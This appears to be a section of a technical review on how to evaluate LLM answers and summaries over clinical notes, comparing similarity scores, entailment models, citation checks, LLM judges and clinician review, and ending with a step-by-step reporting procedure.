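A check against the record also assumes that the record is right. Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci (2026), in *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop*, tested what happens when it isn't. They had a model rewrite a passage in a patient's notes and then, in a second version, add as an open possibility a diagnosis that appeared nowhere in the chart. Another model, Gemma 4 26B, summarised both versions of the record. The added diagnosis carried over into 24.6% of the summaries when it often accompanies the patient's main condition, and into 16.1% when it was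 unrelated.

Scores for the whole summary barely reflected this. ROUGE-L and BERTScore changed by 0.05 points or less out of 100, and an LLM judge's accuracy rating fell by about 0.1 on a five-point scale. None of these changes was statistically distinguishable from zero. A targeted check asked a language model whether each summary mentioned the added diagnosis. It worked much better, agreeing with a clinician on 22 of 24 pairs of summaries.

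The clinician considered 14 of the 24 added diagnoses unsupported. Seven of those had reached a summary, and the clinician thought five would probably lead to unnecessary tests or a change in care. These diagnoses would presumably pass a claim check against the altered record, because the notes now mention them as possibilities. The targeted check worked because the researchers knew which diagnosis to look for.

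### Natural language inference

A natural language inference model, like the one in factENTNLI, can compare texts with less computation than a large language model. It estimates the probability that one text implies the other (*entailment*) and the probability that they contradict each other. In tests by Xie and colleagues on clinical sentence pairs, the inference model TRUE correctly judged whether one sentence implied the other 82% of the time, compared with 91 to 93% for GPT-4.

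AlMannaa and colleagues used an inference model trained on medical text alongside BERTScore and an LLM judge. The inference model separated informed answers from guesses better than BERTScore did. On EHRNoteQA, giving Qwen2.5-32B the patient's notes raised its average entailment score from 11 to 55 out of 100, but raised its BERTScore by only 15 points.

But inference models are sensitive to small wording differences. In one case, the model labeled "no risk" and "low acute risk" as contradictory. An answer that gave a patient's blood pressure as a range could fail against a reference that gave a single value, even though the notes supported the range.

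The methods also ranked systems differently. These are the results on EHRNoteQA for models that had all the notes. The last column is for a multiple-choice version of the same questions, which doesn't need a judge.

| | Judged correctness | Entailment | BERTScore | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 75.5 | 47.1 | 81.0 | 89.3 |
| HuatuoGPT-o1 7B | 72.6 | 45.5 | 78.2 | 78.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 70.5 | 38.1 | 80.0 | 78.8 |
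| Qwen2.5-32B | 67.9 | 55.3 | 81.5 | 91.0 |

Qwen2.5-32B ranks last according to the LLM judge and first in every other column. AlMannaa and colleagues say that QwQ-32B adds compatible details, which may explain why the judge scores it higher, but this doesn't explain why two much smaller models also beat Qwen2.5-32B. In the paper's bootstrap tables, which have different averages, the judge ranks Qwen2.5-32B second, so its last place here may not be reliable. The multiple-choice results can't settle the matter, because choosing an option is easier than writing an answer.

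### Citation precision and recall

If a model cites the passages it used, a reader can check its answer without searching thousands of notes. DocLens scores these citations with two measures. *Citation recall* is the share of statements whose cited passages together fully support them. *Citation precision* is the share of citations that are useful, meaning that the statement has full support and the cited passage either supports it alone or is needed to complete that support.

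Suppose an answer states that apixaban was stopped because of a bleed, and cites a discharge summary, an endoscopy report and a physiotherapy note. The summary records only that the drug was stopped for safety, and the endoscopy report records the bleed. Together they support the statement, so citation recall is 1. Citation precision is 2/3 because the physiotherapy note adds nothing.

Akinrele and colleagues used a simpler version in their study of *MedLoCoMo* questions, checking whether the cited admissions were the ones the benchmark had labelled as evidence. When the models received only recent notes, 63.2% of their answers had at least one valid citation, but citation precision averaged just 13.5%. With the hybrid selection from the whole history, the figures were 87.9% and 41.3%. The check exposed a problem that had barely affected BERTScore.

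Checking whether an answer cites the labelled admissions doesn't show that it reports them correctly. It can also penalise a good citation, because clinicians copy text forward and the same fact may appear in an unlabelled admission. Checking whether the cited passage supports the answer's statement avoids this, but it will accept an outdated sentence that someone copied into a later note. Neither check detects omissions, since an answer that leaves out half of what the question asked for can have perfect citations for the rest.

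### LLM judges

An LLM judge is the most flexible check because its instructions, or rubric, can describe whatever matters for the task. The wording of the rubric determines what the grade means.

AlMannaa and colleagues used three rubrics, for correctness, completeness and faithfulness. The correctness rubric allows additions that don't contradict the reference. If the reference states that a patient went to hospital, an answer that adds "on Tuesday" still gets full marks for correctness. The faithfulness rubric lowers the grade for additions unless the reference or general medical knowledge supports them. The judge never receives the patient's record, so it can't check the day. As a result, an answer with an invented day still gets full marks for correctness, and an answer may lose marks for faithfulness even when the day is right.

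Judges also disagree with one another. AlMannaa and colleagues compared three judges and, for each pair, counted the answers whose correctness grades differed by at least two points on the five-point scale. On EHRNoteQA, the counts ranged from 236 to 690. The team chose Qwen2.5-32B as their judge partly because it conflicted least often with the inference model, but that doesn't show that it agreed best with clinicians.

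In the *MedLoCoMo* study, two Google models, Gemma 4 26B and MedGemma 27B, judged whether the same answers were correct. They agreed on 78.7% of them, with a kappa of 0.575. For 13.2% of all answers, MedGemma accepted what Gemma rejected, and for 8.1% the reverse happened, so measured accuracy was about five points higher with MedGemma as the judge. One of the two had to be wrong whenever they disagreed, so their average error rate was at least 10.7%. It could be much higher, because they may have made some of the same mistakes and no clinician checked either of them.

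In at least one study, BERTScore correlated with expert ratings more strongly than an LLM judge did. Vasilev, Raznitsyna and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Medical Text Summaries Using Automatic Evaluation Metrics and LLM-as-a-Judge Approach*, ran a pilot with 30 patients' records of 1,450 to 4,216 words. Six open models summarised each record for a radiologist about to read an abdominal CT scan, producing 180 summaries. Physicians wrote the references, and 18 experts rated the summaries in small groups. The table shows how strongly BERTScore and the better of two LLM judges (a compressed version of Mistral Small 24B) correlated with the experts' ratings.

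| Criterion | BERTScore | LLM judge |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 0.610 | 0.585 |
| Coherence and structure | 0.406 | 0.224 |
| Grammar and terminology | 0.377 | 0.247 |
| Invented facts | 0.226 | 0.217 |

The table leaves out completeness and redundancy because the paper prints identical figures for both, which is probably a mistake. BERTScore's lead over the judge is clear for structure and language but negligible for relevance and invented facts. BERTScore also had a physician's summary for comparison, and the judge apparently did not. The result is a reason for caution about small judges, but it is little evidence of how a strong model with a reference would do.

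Neither method was good at finding invented facts. In one comparison, both judges caught only two of the nine that the experts had found. The judge also missed a body temperature of 39.0 °C where the record had 36.6 °C.

In a follow-up with 180 summaries and six judges, members of the same group tried to improve the judging by varying the rating scale and the amount of detail in the instructions (Borisov, Burtsev and colleagues, 2026, *Key aspects of fine-tuning and applying LLM-as-a-judge*). One judge gave the same summary 3 out of 4, 4 out of 5, 6 out of 7 and 4 out of 10 for completeness, while noting the same shortcomings each time. Describing every point on the scale didn't give any judge its best overall agreement with the experts, and describing only the two ends worked at least as well.

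They measured agreement with Kendall's W, which runs from 0 to 1 and is easy to misread. For two sets of ratings without ties, it is related to Spearman's correlation ρ by

$$W = \frac{1 + \rho}{2}$$

so a W of 0.5 means no correlation at all. The best result for relevance, 0.76, corresponds to a correlation of about 0.52. For invented facts, W was between 0.37 and 0.55, which is close to no correlation or worse, although ties in yes-or-no ratings can lower it. The judges raised false alarms as well. One reported that a chest x-ray dated 4 April 2025 was missing from the record, when it was there.

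*Evaluating Biomedical Reranking for LLM-Based Question Answering over Longitudinal Clinical Notes* tested whether a better way of ranking passages from clinical notes improved a model's answers to 1,000 questions about 200 bariatric surgery patients. The main measure was judged correctness, with BLEU and ROUGE as secondary measures for the 500 open-ended questions.

| | Earlier ranking | New ranking |
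|---|---|---|
| Judged correct, all questions | 44.8% | 48.6% |
| Judged correct, open-ended questions | 49.6% | 51.8% |
| BLEU-4, open-ended questions | 0.181 | 0.188 |
| ROUGE-L, open-ended questions | 0.391 | 0.409 |

This order of priority makes sense because 48.6% correct is easier to interpret than a ROUGE-L of 0.409. Of the answers written without any notes, 6.4% were judged correct. When the same answers were judged again, the figure was 6.3%, so the judge was at least consistent overall.

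Its 3.8-point gain in correctness is less certain. Qwen3-8B, a small model, wrote the answers, judged them and screened the questions, and nobody validated its grades. The gain is the difference between 123 answers that changed from incorrect to correct and 85 that changed from correct to incorrect. A judge that favours one style of answer could produce a difference of that size.

### Clinician review of a sample

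Clinicians should review some of the answers, because their judgments provide a standard for testing the automatic checks. A random sample gives an estimate of how often the system is wrong. If clinicians review 100 random answers and find no serious errors, the true rate of serious errors could still be as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence. Lowering that limit to 1% would take about 300 answers without a serious error.

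Reviewing the answers on which automatic checks disagree usually finds more errors than spending the same effort on a random sample. But these answers are harder than average, so their error rate doesn't apply to the system as a whole. A good review could include both samples and report them separately.

Clinicians' judgments differ too, partly because they need different information. In the study by Borisov and colleagues, radiologists who mainly treated cancer patients wanted every cycle of therapy in the summary, while those who read preventive scans considered this redundant. Reviewers therefore need to know who asked the question and why. They should also judge answers without knowing which system wrote them, and at least two should review each answer independently so that their agreement can be measured.

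### When a similarity score is enough

A similarity score is enough to detect that an update has changed a system's output, and Soni and Demner-Fushman also suggest this use. Computing the score takes far less time than using judges. In the pilot by Vasilev and colleagues, the models took 25 seconds on average to write a summary, and the judges took 85 and 200 seconds to grade one.

For example, Liu and colleagues inserted model-written summaries into patients' records until these made up a quarter of the text, then compared the results with those from records that contained the same amount of copied human text. ROUGE-L for the final summaries fell by 0.66 to 1.13 points with all seven models that read the records. The drop was smaller than the normal variation between two runs on one record, so the researchers could detect it only by averaging over about 300 matched pairs.

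ROUGE-L didn't show what had changed. A claim check showed that the main model's summaries had become longer and made more claims that weren't in the reference, while the share of contradictions hardly changed.

Similarity scores can also be enough to choose between systems that differ a lot. *When Reasoning Hurts* (Faisal, 2026) compared three models that wrote visit notes from 326 conversations, with and without a reasoning mode. GPT-5.4 without reasoning ranked first both on the average of seven similarity scores and with each of two LLM judges. Turning reasoning on lowered its average similarity score from 0.515 to 0.454 and the judges' ratings by 0.8 and 1.1 points out of 5. However, both judges had the reference note, so they may have rewarded similar wording, and no clinician rated the notes.

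### A procedure for reporting results

A claim that a system answers questions about patients correctly needs other results alongside a similarity score. This procedure starts with the checks that take the least effort.

1. **Measure the score floor.** Score answers that the model writes without the record, and answers to other questions about the same patient. The no-record answers show how much a model can get from the question alone, which for BERTScore on EHRNoteQA was 66.56 out of 100. The swapped answers show how much it can get from the patient's usual vocabulary. Do this for LLM judges as well, since a judge that accepts many swapped answers isn't checking them properly.

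2. **Report entity precision and recall separately.** A missing drug and an extra diagnosis need different follow-up, and F1 doesn't tell them apart. State which program found the entities, which types it counted and how it matched them, so that others know which scores are comparable.

3. **Check assertion status and dates.** Test whether the answer has each important fact as present, absent, possible or past, and whether it comes from the admission in question. Neither an entity score nor a claim check against the whole record will reliably catch an answer from the wrong admission. Questions with a known wrong-admission answer, like the one about furosemide, are a useful test.

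4. **Verify claims against the record.** Split each answer into claims that include their dates, and check them against the notes instead of the reference. Report "contradicted" and "not found" separately, because a claim may be missing from the retrieved passages but present elsewhere in the record. This step doesn't detect omissions, so report claim recall against the reference too.

5. **Count errors by severity.** Report how many answers per 100 have an error that could change treatment, how many have a lesser error and how many have only harmless flaws. Include omissions, such as a missing allergy. An average would let many correct minor details hide one dangerous mistake. Clinicians should define the levels before they see the answers, with examples from the task.

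6. **Validate the automatic checks on clinician-rated answers from the same task.** Agreement on discharge summaries or short excerpts may not carry over to questions about a long record. Report how many serious errors each check catches and how many of its warnings are false. Suppose clinicians find serious errors in 20 of 200 answers, and a check flags 30 answers, 15 of them correctly. It catches 75% of the serious errors, and half its warnings are false. Its overall agreement with the clinicians is 90%, but a check that never flagged anything would also agree with them on 90% of the answers.
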